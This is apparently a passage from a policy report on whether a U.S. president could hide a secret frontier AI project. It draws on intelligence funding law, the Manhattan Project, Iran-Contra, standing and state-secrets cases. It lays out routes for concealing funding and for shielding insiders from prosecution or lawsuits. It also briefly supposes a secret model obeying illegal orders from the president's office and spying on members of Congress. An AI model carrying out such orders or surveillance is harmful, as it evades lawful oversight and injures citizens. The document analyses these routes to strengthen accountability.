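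The U.S. Code's *Funding of intelligence activities* section adds a rule for intelligence agencies, which normally may spend money on an activity only if Congress has "specifically authorized" that use. A Senate explanation of the rule, in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993), lists two other situations in which they may spend. An agency may draw on a CIA contingency reserve or move money from a less urgent activity to an unforeseen one, but it must notify the congressional committees in either case. An agency may never spend money on an activity that Congress has refused to fund, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3094*. An agency can therefore lawfully keep an intelligence project secret from the public, but not from the committees that fund it.

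### How secret money moves

A classified annex to a public bill or committee report contains the details of most secret spending. For example, the public pages of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51* give the total request for national intelligence in fiscal 2026, and an annex covers the rest. The Senate Appropriations Committee's published statement on that year's defense spending relies partly on classified annexes to define a "program, project, and activity".

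Officials can also use a cover account, a public budget line that pays for something its title does not suggest. The journalist Tim Weiner found that the Air Force used much of its budget this way.

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, now part of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, also lets the CIA send money to other agencies or receive money from them regardless of laws that limit such transfers. The transfers need approval only from the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. The CIA's director can then account for confidential spending with only a signed certificate. The Air Force could therefore receive $500 million for "computing infrastructure" and pass it to the CIA, which could spend it, without showing receipts to any outside auditor, on a model that attacks power grids.

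Congress has since added some conditions. The CIA or the Pentagon must notify both appropriations committees before moving money between them for an activity that they have not already justified to Congress, according to CounselStack's *Limitation on transfer of funds between CIA and Department of Defense*. Since 2022 the U.S. Code has also required the CIA director to report any "novel and significant expenditure" to the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees. A data center for a frontier model would surely count, but the director has 30 days after spending the money to report it.

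The CIA also has an exception to the Antideficiency Act that would suit a data center. It can sign a lease for up to 15 years with only enough money to cover the first year and the cost of ending the lease early. To keep the lease, it needs Congress to fund that particular project again, so at least a few appropriators would have to know about the project.

In July 2025, The New York Times reported that the Air Force had moved $934 million from its new Sentinel nuclear missile program to an unnamed classified project. Congressional budget staff suspected that the money was paying to refit a jet that Qatar had given to President Trump. They knew about the transfer because the Pentagon had listed it in a document for Congress, but the document did not name the project that received the money.

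### Why a taxpayer cannot demand the accounts

In 1967 a taxpayer named William Richardson asked the Government Printing Office for the accounts that the Constitution requires. The Treasury directed him to its statement of the government's finances, which did not itemize the CIA's spending. He sued, calling the statement "a fraudulent document" and arguing that the CIA's system of certificates was unconstitutional.

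The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Richardson by five votes to four in *United States v. Richardson* (1974). The justices held that he lacked standing to sue because he had not suffered a direct personal injury, only one that every member of the public shared. They therefore did not decide whether the secrecy was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger acknowledged the argument that if Richardson could not sue, nobody could, but he thought this suggested that the Constitution had left the matter to Congress and the voters.

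Burger's answer is a little circular, because he told Richardson to take his complaint to the polls when the complaint was that Richardson could not vote intelligently without knowing what the CIA spent. But Burger also wrote that Congress has "plenary power" to demand whatever accounts it wants, and that it could pass a law letting taxpayers sue. In 1998 the Court let voters sue for campaign finance information that a statute entitled them to see. A law requiring the government to publish its spending on AI might therefore be enforceable in court, though the justices have since become stricter about standing.

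Private lawsuits are a weak check on a president who ignores a spending law, even when the law is public. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had appropriated. In a preliminary order, the majority thought that the Impoundment Control Act, the 1974 law on withheld money, probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. The Act instead lets the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, sue.

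### What the public can see

Since 2007, the director of national intelligence has had to publish the total that Congress appropriates for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, according to *IC Budget*, a page from the director's office (ODNI). The program funds the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies that serve national policymakers. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports a total of $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon disclosed another $30.9 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no statute requires the Pentagon to publish its figure.

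Together the two programs received $109 billion, up from $101.1 billion the year before. The black budget is larger because it also includes the Pentagon's spending on developing secret weapons, which does not count as intelligence spending.

For fiscal 2027, ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) lists a request of $81.9 billion, the same amount the director requested for 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists $50 billion, about $19 billion more than the military program received in 2026. Its only explanation is that the request fits the secretary's "strategic priorities". Although the requested increase is public, only people with access to the classified details can tell whether any of it is for AI.

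### How the Army paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) that some of the money came from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and the rest from "Expediting Production", an account he supervised. When the Army needed more, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" at closed sessions of the House subcommittee that funded the military.

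By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than the Army could keep diverting from other work. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the government's senior scientist, Vannevar Bush, met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two parties' leaders in the House, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June, Stimson and Bush met four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The officials asked all seven to hide the money and discourage questions about it.

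Congress then approved $800 million under "expediting production" in a military spending bill. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* interviews Catie Edmondson, the New York Times reporter who later traced the money. She searched the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody asking about it. The leaders had left few records. One senator learned of the secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Rayburn later said that he had caught one of the informed members talking to a reporter. He said he told the reporter that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter did not write it.

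Other members still noticed that something was going on, mostly because the project was so big. Patterson wrote in February 1945 that it employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress were hearing about it, including rumors of waste, from constituents. Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending had once decided to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, but the Army had refused. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee that funded the military, had also tried to visit a site, but Patterson had talked him out of it.

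That month the Army wanted to move more War Department money into Expediting Production. Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object. But Engel was angry, and on 24 February Patterson and General Groves met him and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them he did not know what the project was himself. Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

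The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report that Wednesday, so the Army had to decide by Tuesday night whether to give Engel anything. Patterson recommended showing him a rough list of what the Army had spent on land, housing, roads and factories, and letting two senators and two representatives tour the main sites. After Roosevelt had died and Truman had approved the trip, Engel and a few colleagues visited the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee. Groves wrote that the visitors asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking all of Groves's stories at face value.

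A handful of leaders could get $800 million through Congress without a debate, but the Army had to keep asking for more money, and each request gave someone like Engel a chance to object. It also helped the Army that the bomb cost less than one percent of what the country spent on the war.

### Could the government hide the cost of a frontier model?

Frontier AI needs money on a similar scale. In September 2025 OpenAI described Stargate, its data center program with several partners, as a $500 billion commitment for ten gigawatts of capacity, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. At that rate, the first site, planned at about 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, would cost roughly $60 billion. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a year of it would cost around half a billion dollars at six cents per kilowatt-hour.

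Companies also rent computers. Press reports that month put OpenAI's contract with the cloud company Oracle at $300 billion over about five years, or $60 billion a year for roughly 4.5 gigawatts. The table compares these figures with the $109 billion the two intelligence programs received in fiscal 2026. The last two rows assume the same cost per gigawatt.

| What the government would pay for | Approximate cost | Share of one year's intelligence spending |
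|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt training site | $50 billion | 46% |
| A year of computing at the rate of the Oracle contract | $60 billion | 55% |
| 50-megawatt site to adapt and run an existing model | $2.5 billion | 2.3% |
| 10 megawatts of rented computing for a year | $130 million | 0.1% |

The cost in the first row is more than that of the whole Manhattan Project, which would be about $33 billion today at the rate Statecraft uses to convert wartime dollars. Building the site over three years would cost nearly $17 billion a year. The intelligence agencies could not fund that without making cuts their overseers would notice. The Pentagon could more plausibly spread the cost over cover accounts, because its budget is about a trillion dollars a year. Most members of Congress might not notice, just as most did not notice the Manhattan Project's spending in 1944.

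Appropriators would be much harder to fool. They read the annexes that most of their colleagues do not, and hiding an item that size from them year after year would probably require false statements from officials in several offices. In form A, where the government runs the laboratory, a president could therefore hide the cost of a new frontier model from the public, but probably not from the committees that fund it.

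A president might not need to build a new data center for a secret AI project. The government could take an existing model, train it further on classified data and run it at a 50-megawatt site, which would hold tens of thousands of AI chips. That would cost about as much as a medium-sized weapons program. The National Security Agency's publicly known data center in Utah has a planned capacity of 65 megawatts. The government could change the work done at a site like that without any visible construction.

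The Pentagon also has some money that it does not need to request every year. In July 2025 Congress gave it about $150 billion outside the annual spending bills, most of it available until September 2029. Congress specified what this money was for, but a president who already has several years' funding has less reason to answer a member of Congress who questions the spending, as Engel did.

### When investors have already paid

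In form B, where a company works under a classified contract, and form C, where it cooperates informally, private investors have already paid for the chips and for training the model. The government only needs computing time. The 10 megawatts in the table could give a few hundred officials heavy use of a frontier model, and an agency could pay for this from an ordinary cloud services budget.

Private companies are also building data centers for secret government work. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for federal agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across its ordinary government cloud and its clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. Congress did not have to appropriate the money first. It will see the cost only as agencies pay for what they use, perhaps in dozens of separate invoices.

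This arrangement spares taxpayers the risk that the chips will soon be obsolete, and it lets agencies stop paying for a service that disappoints them. But members of Congress lose the chance to debate one large construction request before the computers exist.

In form C, the government might pay almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI products to federal agencies for $1. These were public offers of ordinary services, and the companies presumably hoped to win paying customers. A company could offer a president's staff a special version of its model on similar terms, and appropriations committees would have no reason to notice a $1 charge.

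Congress has dealt with outside money before, when officials in the 1980s paid for a secret war partly with profits from arms sales. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, intelligence agencies may now spend money that Congress did not appropriate only under reporting procedures agreed with the intelligence committees. This rule would cover a company's cash gift to the CIA for a secret AI project. It would be harder to apply if the company gave no money but ran the model for officials on its own servers. The officials' lawyers could argue that the agency had received a service and spent no "funds".

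The Antideficiency Act's ban on unpaid work might help, but government lawyers have long read it to allow free services if the provider agrees in writing not to seek payment later. Some agencies can also accept gifts. During a government shutdown in October 2025, the Pentagon took $130 million from a private donor to help pay the troops. The Pentagon did not name the donor, but the New York Times soon did. Some lawyers questioned whether the Antideficiency Act allowed the Pentagon to spend the gift on salaries. That same month, the White House listed the donors to Trump's new ballroom, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A ballroom is very different from a weapon, but companies with large AI businesses were paying for a president's project that Congress had not funded.

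Congress could still write an effective funding ban without knowing the project's name, because Congress pays the salaries of the officials who would operate the model. The ban would cover any spending, including staff time, on a frontier model that agencies had not reported to a committee. It would also make cooperation risky for civil servants, though a president's closest aides might expect a pardon.

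### Contracts, power lines and chip orders

A project this large would be hard to hide if it needed a new site, whoever paid for it. A utility has to plan for a gigawatt of demand years ahead, and state regulators often review the new lines and power stations. Local officials issue building and water permits. Nvidia or another chipmaker would know about an order for hundreds of thousands of chips, and other suppliers would know about large orders for cooling equipment and transformers. Construction would take thousands of workers, some of whom would talk to their representatives, as Manhattan Project workers did in 1945.

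Outsiders have more tools now than Engel had. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, flew a thermal camera over the site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI was training its models. The images showed 33 gas turbines running, more than twice the number the company had sought a permit for. Commercial satellites can photograph a new data center anywhere in the country.

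Most of these people would see only a data center. A utility knows how much electricity a site uses but not what the computers are doing. Developers often have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements before naming the company behind a project. Agencies publish most of their contracts, but not the classified ones. A chipmaker may know that it sold chips to a cloud company but not that the cloud company's customer is an intelligence agency.

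In form C there may be no new site to find. If a company gave a president's office one percent of a gigawatt data center that it already ran for paying customers, the power bill and chip orders would look the same as before. Its shareholders would not notice a cost that small, and its auditors would have little reason to ask. The company's engineers would have the best chance of noticing, because they assign the machines and can see which accounts are using them.

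## What does the Iran-Contra affair show about operations hidden from Congress?

Between 1984 and 1986, President Reagan's staff kept a war going in Central America after Congress had cut off its funding. They paid for the war with foreign gifts, private donations and the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Much more is known about this operation than about most secret ones, because prosecutors spent seven years on it and eventually obtained cabinet members' private notes.

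### What the Boland amendments forbade

In December 1981 Reagan signed a finding that let the CIA support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, led the effort in Congress to limit this support. The table is based on a White House legal memo in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* folder.

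| In force | What Congress allowed or forbade |
|---|---|
| December 1982 to December 1983 | The CIA and the Pentagon could not spend that year's defense money "for the purpose of overthrowing" Nicaragua's government or provoking a war between Nicaragua and Honduras |
| December 1983 to October 1984 | Agencies involved in intelligence could spend at most $24 million on the contras' military operations |
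| October 1984 to December 1985 | Those agencies could spend nothing on military operations, "directly or indirectly"; from August 1985 other agencies could provide $27 million in humanitarian aid |
| December 1985 to October 1986 | Agencies could provide $13 million in communications equipment, related training and intelligence advice |
| From October 1986 | The government could provide $100 million, including military aid |

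The House passed the first Boland Amendment by 411 votes to 0, partly because it restricted so little. The administration argued that it could keep funding the contras as long as the United States was not itself trying to overthrow the Sandinistas, even though the contras plainly were. In April 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbors, and senators of both parties complained that the agency had not properly told them. Congress then passed the October 1984 ban, known as Boland II, which Boland told the House had "no exceptions".

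The ban came with a promise to vote again after February 1985, according to the congressional investigators' full report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). When Congress voted that April, the Senate approved $14 million for the contras, but the House rejected the money.

### The White House staff takes over

Reagan had told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the contras together "body and soul". McFarlane gave the job to Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC). The council is supposed to coordinate policy among departments, not run operations.

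Foreign money was already reaching the contras when Boland II passed. Saudi Arabia began giving them $1 million a month in mid-1984 and doubled this in 1985, for a total of $32 million. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) counted $34 million from foreign governments and $2.7 million from private American donors. North briefed groups of donors at the White House complex, and some posed for photographs with the president.

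North's colleagues disagreed about whether Boland II applied to them. McFarlane later testified that it did. In September 1985 Bretton Sciaroni, the lawyer for a White House board on intelligence oversight, concluded that it did not, because the NSC merely coordinated and had "no operational role". Nobody had told him that North was running an operation, and he had never practiced law before taking the job. He still warned that the ban might cover North personally if the Pentagon paid North's salary, which it did.

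John Poindexter, who replaced McFarlane that December, kept the opinion secret. He later explained that if Congress had learned of the argument, it would have closed the loophole. A secret legal opinion about an AI project could be just as useful to a president, because Congress would not know that it needed to change the law.

### Missiles for hostages

In the summer of 1985, Israel proposed selling American-made missiles to Iran in return for seven American hostages held in Lebanon. The secretaries of state and defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, objected that this was a straight trade of arms for hostages and probably illegal. Reagan approved it anyway. Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and the kidnappers released one hostage. Israel shipped 18 anti-aircraft missiles in November, but the kidnappers released no more hostages in return.

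Reagan had not signed a finding for any of this. In early December he signed one that was supposed to authorize the November shipment retroactively. Poindexter destroyed it about a year later because, he testified, it would have embarrassed the president politically. In January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, for direct American sales, and decided not to tell Congress. By November 1986 the kidnappers had released three hostages in all.

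North handled the sales through the same people who were supplying the contras, mainly Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner, Albert Hakim. Their network of companies and Swiss bank accounts, which they called the Enterprise, took in more than $47.6 million, according to *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, a chapter of the independent counsel's final report. In 1986 it received $30.3 million for government missiles and parts but paid the government only $12.2 million. After expenses, it kept about $16 million that belonged to the United States. Secord testified that $3.5 million of the Iran money reached the contras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3.5 Million From Iran Sale Went to Contras*.

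The Enterprise also spent $17.6 million, much of it from the earlier donations, on weapons and other support for the contras. By mid-1986 it had cargo planes, an airstrip in Costa Rica and 25 salaried staff to drop supplies to the contras. Secord, Hakim and a third partner took most of the $4.6 million in profits on the contras' weapons. They used a shell company named after their Portuguese supplier to hide their markups from the contras.

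North testified that William Casey, the CIA director, wanted a permanent "off-the-shelf" organization that could act anywhere in the world without involving Congress. Casey died before he could answer, and nearly all the evidence of his role comes from North. But the Enterprise had already gone beyond its original purpose. *Iran-Contra Affair* records that it bought a ship for other secret missions, spent $100,000 on radios for a foreign political party, and paid about $16,000 for a security system at North's house.

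### How it came out

Congress had reasons to be suspicious. In the summer of 1985, newspapers reported that NSC staff were raising money for the contras and helping them militarily. Three congressional committees asked McFarlane about it, and he assured them that the staff were obeying the letter and spirit of the law. In August 1986, members of the House Intelligence Committee questioned North in person, and he denied it too. The members had asked the right questions but had no documents to check the answers against.

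On 5 October 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of Secord's planes. The only survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, said he worked for the CIA. Reagan and his officials denied any connection with the flight. On 3 November a Lebanese magazine, Ash Shiraa, revealed the arms sales to Iran (Levin Center, *The Iran-Contra Affair*, 2022). Attorney General Edwin Meese began an inquiry. North had failed to shred a memo about the diversion of money to the contras, and one of Meese's staff found it on 22 November. Meese announced the diversion three days later.

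None of the formal checks was the first to discover either operation. The rules on spending, findings and notice to Congress all relied on officials to report their own actions. Shultz and Weinberger opposed the arms sales in private, but neither told Congress. The Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* adds that both later gave misleading testimony about how much they had known. North's support for the contras was also hardly a secret abroad. He testified that the Soviet, Cuban and Nicaraguan press knew about it.

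The contra operation comes close to executive capture, because a small group carried out a policy that Congress had forbidden, and for two years nobody outside it could stop them. It is harder to say whether they did it for their own ends, because Reagan openly supported the contras and thought that helping them served the country.

### Convictions and pardons

Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel whom a panel of judges appointed in December 1986, charged 14 people. The Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* lists 11 convictions. Appeals courts threw out North's and Poindexter's convictions because both men had testified to Congress under a promise that prosecutors would not use their words against them. Millions had watched North's testimony on television, and the courts thought such testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trials. Another case ended when the first Bush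 administration refused to release classified evidence.

On 24 December 1992, a month before he left office, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people. Four had been convicted: McFarlane, Elliott Abrams of the State Department, and the CIA officers Alan Fiers and Clair George. Weinberger and another CIA officer, Duane Clarridge, were still awaiting trial. That left five convictions, all of private citizens. The only person who went to prison was Thomas Clines, the third partner in the arms sales, who was convicted of tax offenses.

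Bush had a personal interest in the outcome. He had been vice president during the affair and knew about the arms sales. Weinberger's lawyers had indicated they planned to call him as a witness at the trial, which was less than two weeks away. Walsh's office had also just learned that Bush had kept a relevant diary and not produced it, despite a request in 1987.

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported the objection that the prosecutions should never have happened because Walsh was trying to criminalize "a political dispute between the executive and legislative branches over foreign policy." That fairly describes the argument about aid to the contras, but it is a poor defense of lying to Congress, since members cannot argue their side if officials lie to them about the facts.

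The pardon power could make insiders on a secret AI project much less afraid of prosecution. A president can pardon people before anyone has charged them, and neither Congress nor the courts can reverse it. But a pardon covers only federal crimes that have already been committed, so a president cannot formally excuse an engineer's future crimes. He can hint that he will pardon her later, but she would have to trust him to remember her and to act before he leaves office. McFarlane waited nearly five years after his guilty plea, and his pardon came from a different president. A pardon also makes it harder to refuse to testify about the pardoned crimes on the ground of self-incrimination. The promise of a pardon would probably reassure close aides more than a company's engineers.

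### What each side thought the Constitution allowed

Three of the five Republican senators on the investigating committees joined the Democrats in the majority report. The majority argued mainly that raising money elsewhere for a war Congress had refused to fund made the power of the purse meaningless, and that the missiles belonged to the government, so the profits from selling them did too. The majority could not establish whether Reagan knew about the diversion, but held him responsible because the Constitution requires a president to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

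The minority, led by Representative Dick Cheney, admitted that the administration had made mistakes, including withholding notice of the Iran sales for "a length of time that stretches credulity", a phrase quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Minority Concedes Reagan Erred*. But the minority considered these "mistakes in judgment and nothing more". In excerpts published by PBS, it argued that presidents had always conducted diplomacy and covert action without specific permission from Congress, and that Reagan was exercising his own constitutional powers in much of what he did. On this view, Congress can refuse to pay for something but cannot use its control of funding to take over the president's job. The journalist Charlie Savage notes that the minority's defense rested partly on the claim that the Boland amendment was itself unconstitutional.

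Defenders of the administration also complained that Congress kept changing its mind, passing five versions of the law in four years. Some went further than Cheney. In *The Constitution and Covert Action*, Fein called the laws requiring findings and notice to Congress "flagrantly unconstitutional".

The minority had a reasonable point about diplomacy. If Reagan had only told the Saudi king that he hoped the contras would survive, Congress probably could not have forbidden the conversation. The argument is much weaker for an organization that spent the proceeds from selling government property, and it does not excuse lying or shredding documents. Reagan had also signed Boland II. If his staff believed the law was unconstitutional or did not apply to them, they could have said so and let Congress respond.

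No court decided between the two views. The trial judge upheld the central conspiracy charge in principle, but prosecutors had to drop it because the administration would not release secret material that North needed for his defense. As vice president, Cheney was still recommending the minority report to people who wanted to understand his view of presidential power, according to FindLaw's *Vice President Cheney and the Fight Over Inherent Presidential Powers*. A future administration could use the report to defend a secret AI project aimed at a foreign country. It would offer little support for using the same system on Americans, because the report's argument depends on the president's role in foreign affairs.

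### What Congress changed

Shulsky points out in *The Iran-Contra Affair and the Intelligence Oversight Process* that the committees blamed the affair on individuals who disobeyed the law rather than on gaps in the law, but still proposed changing it. Congress adopted several of their proposals in the 1991 law on findings. That law covers every agency and source of money, and it would have ruled out Reagan's retroactive finding. Congress also gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989.

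Congress did not adopt the committees' first recommendation, to require notice within 48 hours of every finding. Nor did it make findings expire after a year unless the president renewed them. In 1987 Reagan ordered the NSC staff not to run covert operations, but a later president can cancel such an order. Lying to a committee is the same crime today as it was in 1986, and the committee still has to discover the lie.

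### Could an AI project stay hidden the same way?

North needed many people besides the Enterprise's staff, including fundraisers, CIA officers in Central America and the US ambassador to Costa Rica. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that secrecy hid the operation for about two years but left it with "too narrow a base" for its ambitions. North could not ask the State Department's experts for help with Iran, for example, and at one point left Hakim to negotiate alone. A president who used a special version of a company's model, as in form C, might need only a few aides and the engineers who ran it.

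A secret AI project could cost a similar amount. The Enterprise's $47.6 million would be roughly $140 million today, about the price of renting 10 megawatts of computing for a year. The donor might be an AI company that provided the computing for free, instead of a Saudi king. Either donor may expect something in return. Secord told the committees, "Where there is a quid, there is a quo." A company might want a contract or a lenient regulator.

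Private operators also caused trouble for North. Hakim hoped to make a fortune in Iran, so he had a reason to accept almost any deal. In October 1986 a New York businessman threatened to expose the arms sales unless the people who had financed them got their money. A large AI company would be a more dependable partner because it would not need to profit from each transaction. But it would have more people who could object, and its engineers would understand the system much better than the officials using it.

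The biggest difference is that a secret AI project could be harder for outsiders to discover. The contra operation needed bases in three Central American countries, and Costa Rica's president, Oscar Arias, put the airstrip there off limits. The arms sales involved Israel, Iran and several middlemen, none of whom Reagan could order to keep quiet. An AI model running in an American data center may need no foreign government's cooperation, and it involves no supply flights that could be shot down. It does leave computer records, though. North shredded paper, but White House backup tapes preserved messages that he and Poindexter thought they had deleted. At an AI company, the people running the project might also be the ones able to find such records, so investigators would need to get to the records quickly.

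In some ways, a secret AI project would be easier to oversee than Iran-Contra was. The Enterprise could buy rifles and old cargo planes from many dealers, whereas only a few companies can supply a frontier model. If those companies refused, a president would have to compel them or build his own model. Since training a new model would be much harder to hide, Iran-Contra is a better guide to the secret use of an existing one.

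The affair is also a limited guide to the use of AI at home. The contras could not stop Congress from investigating, but a president could use an AI system to read committee members' messages or identify their sources. Americans targeted this way might notice and go to court or to a reporter, which Nicaraguan villagers could not easily do. North's associates did try to influence politics at home, however. His fundraiser Carl Channell paid for television advertisements against Representative Michael Barnes, who had been asking about the NSC staff's work for the contras. Channell later boasted to North that he had helped ensure Barnes's defeat.

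## Could the courts reach a secret AI project?

Federal judges serve for life, so a president who loses in court cannot replace the judge. But judges can act only when someone brings them a case, and if the case concerns a secret program, the government can often end it before the court decides whether the program is legal.

Suppose a lawyer who works for the president's political opponents suspects that officials are using a secret AI model to read her email and work out her clients' plans. She sues the officials and asks a judge to make them stop.

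### Proving an injury

She first needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the officials caused and the court can remedy. Reading her email would count as an injury, but she has to show that it happened or is about to. The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) could not show this. They were lawyers, journalists, human rights researchers and others who talked to foreigners abroad for their work. They challenged a 2008 law that made it easier to monitor such people, and they expected the government to listen in on their conversations.

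The justices held, by five votes to four, that the plaintiffs could not sue. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs were relying on a series of guesses. For the injury to occur, the government would have to target their contacts, use the 2008 law instead of some other power, get approval from the special court that supervises such surveillance, and succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications. The plaintiffs would also have to be party to the communications intercepted. Some said they had taken expensive precautions, but Alito did not accept the expense as an injury, because people could then gain the right to sue by spending money.

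Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is more convincing about the odds of interception. The government had already intercepted 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails of one plaintiff's client under an earlier law. In 2011 the surveillance court approved 1,674 of the government's 1,676 applications, and the government withdrew the other two. Assuming only that the government was doing its job, Breyer concluded that it would probably intercept some of the plaintiffs' conversations.

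The opposition lawyer would have a harder case than these plaintiffs, who could read the law they were challenging. She would have to show that the AI project existed, that it had targeted her, and that officials had not learned her clients' plans from an ordinary wiretap or an informant. She could ask the judge to question the officials in private, but Alito rejected a similar suggestion in *Clapper*, partly because a terrorist would learn from the judge's next ruling whether he was under surveillance. Alito also repeated the Court's answer to William Richardson, the taxpayer who wanted the CIA's accounts, that a person does not gain the right to sue because nobody else has it.

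A leak can solve this problem. In June 2013, about three months after the decision, the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden broke secrecy rules by revealing an order that made Verizon hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the order affected it only because of this leak. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the group sue and held that Congress had never authorized the phone records program.

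### The widows and the accident report

If a leak gives the lawyer standing, she still needs evidence that the officials broke the law. The government can try to withhold that evidence under the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security.

The modern privilege comes from a lawsuit over a plane crash. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, even when the trial judge offered to read it privately first, so the judge treated negligence as proved and ruled for the widows.

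In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), Chief Justice Fred Vinson reversed that judgment. He required the head of the department to consider the matter personally and make a formal claim of privilege. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. Vinson also wrote that judges should not insist on seeing the evidence, even in private, if the circumstances already persuade them of the danger. He doubted the widows' need because the Air Force had offered to let them question the surviving crew. The widows later settled for 75 percent of their original award.

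In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found through an internet search that the Air Force had declassified the report. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) said that the papers attributed the crash to poor maintenance and training. Fisher testified to Congress in 2008, in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, that the papers contained nothing secret about the electronic equipment.

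The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), Judge Ruggero Aldisert ruled against them. He wrote that the Air Force's sworn statements could reasonably mean that the workings of the B-29 itself were secret, so the statements were not clearly false. He also noted that the report named the squadron and mentioned flights at 20,000 feet, and that it was nearly impossible to know which small details a Soviet spy would have wanted. Fisher answered that newspaper readers had known the altitude the day after the crash, and that a judge could have blacked out anything sensitive.

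Fisher's argument is stronger. Aldisert applied an extremely demanding standard for reopening an old case, and clearing the Air Force of fraud did not show that it needed to withhold the report. The report contained the evidence of negligence that the widows had wanted.

The same thing could happen with a test report showing that a secret model obeyed illegal orders from the president's office. Officials could honestly say that releasing the report would help attackers, and under *Reynolds* a judge might accept that reason without reading the report.

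### Secrets that are already public

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) extended the state secrets privilege to facts that were already public. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay whom the CIA had tortured, wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had held him there. But the CIA had never confirmed it, and its director swore that confirmation would damage the agency's relationships with foreign spy services.

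The Court accepted this and also held that confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA, because they had worked directly for the agency and had a central role in the program. By the same reasoning, the government could stop engineers at an AI company from testifying about a classified contract, even if newspapers had already described the project. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissented and, according to the legal journalist Amy Howe, accused the government of using the privilege to avoid embarrassment.

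A day later the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*. Three Muslim men in California said the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques to spy on people because of their religion. The informant had publicly admitted his role, so the men had unusually good evidence. They relied on a provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that lets judges examine secret surveillance material in private, and an appeals court agreed that this procedure replaced the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the provision never mentions the privilege. If Congress wants judges to examine evidence about a secret AI project, it will have to pass a law that clearly overrides the privilege.

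The privilege can also end a whole lawsuit. In 2010 a divided appeals court dismissed a suit by five men who accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of arranging flights to places where the CIA or foreign governments tortured them. The majority thought the company could not defend itself without risking disclosure of state secrets. An AI company that helped officials spy on Americans might get the same protection.

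### Contracts that nobody can enforce

During the Civil War, President Lincoln hired William Lloyd to spy on the Confederacy for $200 a month. The government paid only his expenses, and after his death his estate sued for the rest. In *Totten v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court threw out the case without considering any evidence, because the lawsuit itself would expose a secret agreement. The Court applied the same rule in 2005 to two people who said the CIA had promised to support them in return for spying during the Cold War.

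This matters most for form B, in which a company works under a classified contract. A company might agree to supply a model on condition that the government never uses it on Americans. If officials broke that condition and the contract was for secret intelligence work, a court might refuse to hear the company's complaint. The company would be better protected if it could switch the model off.

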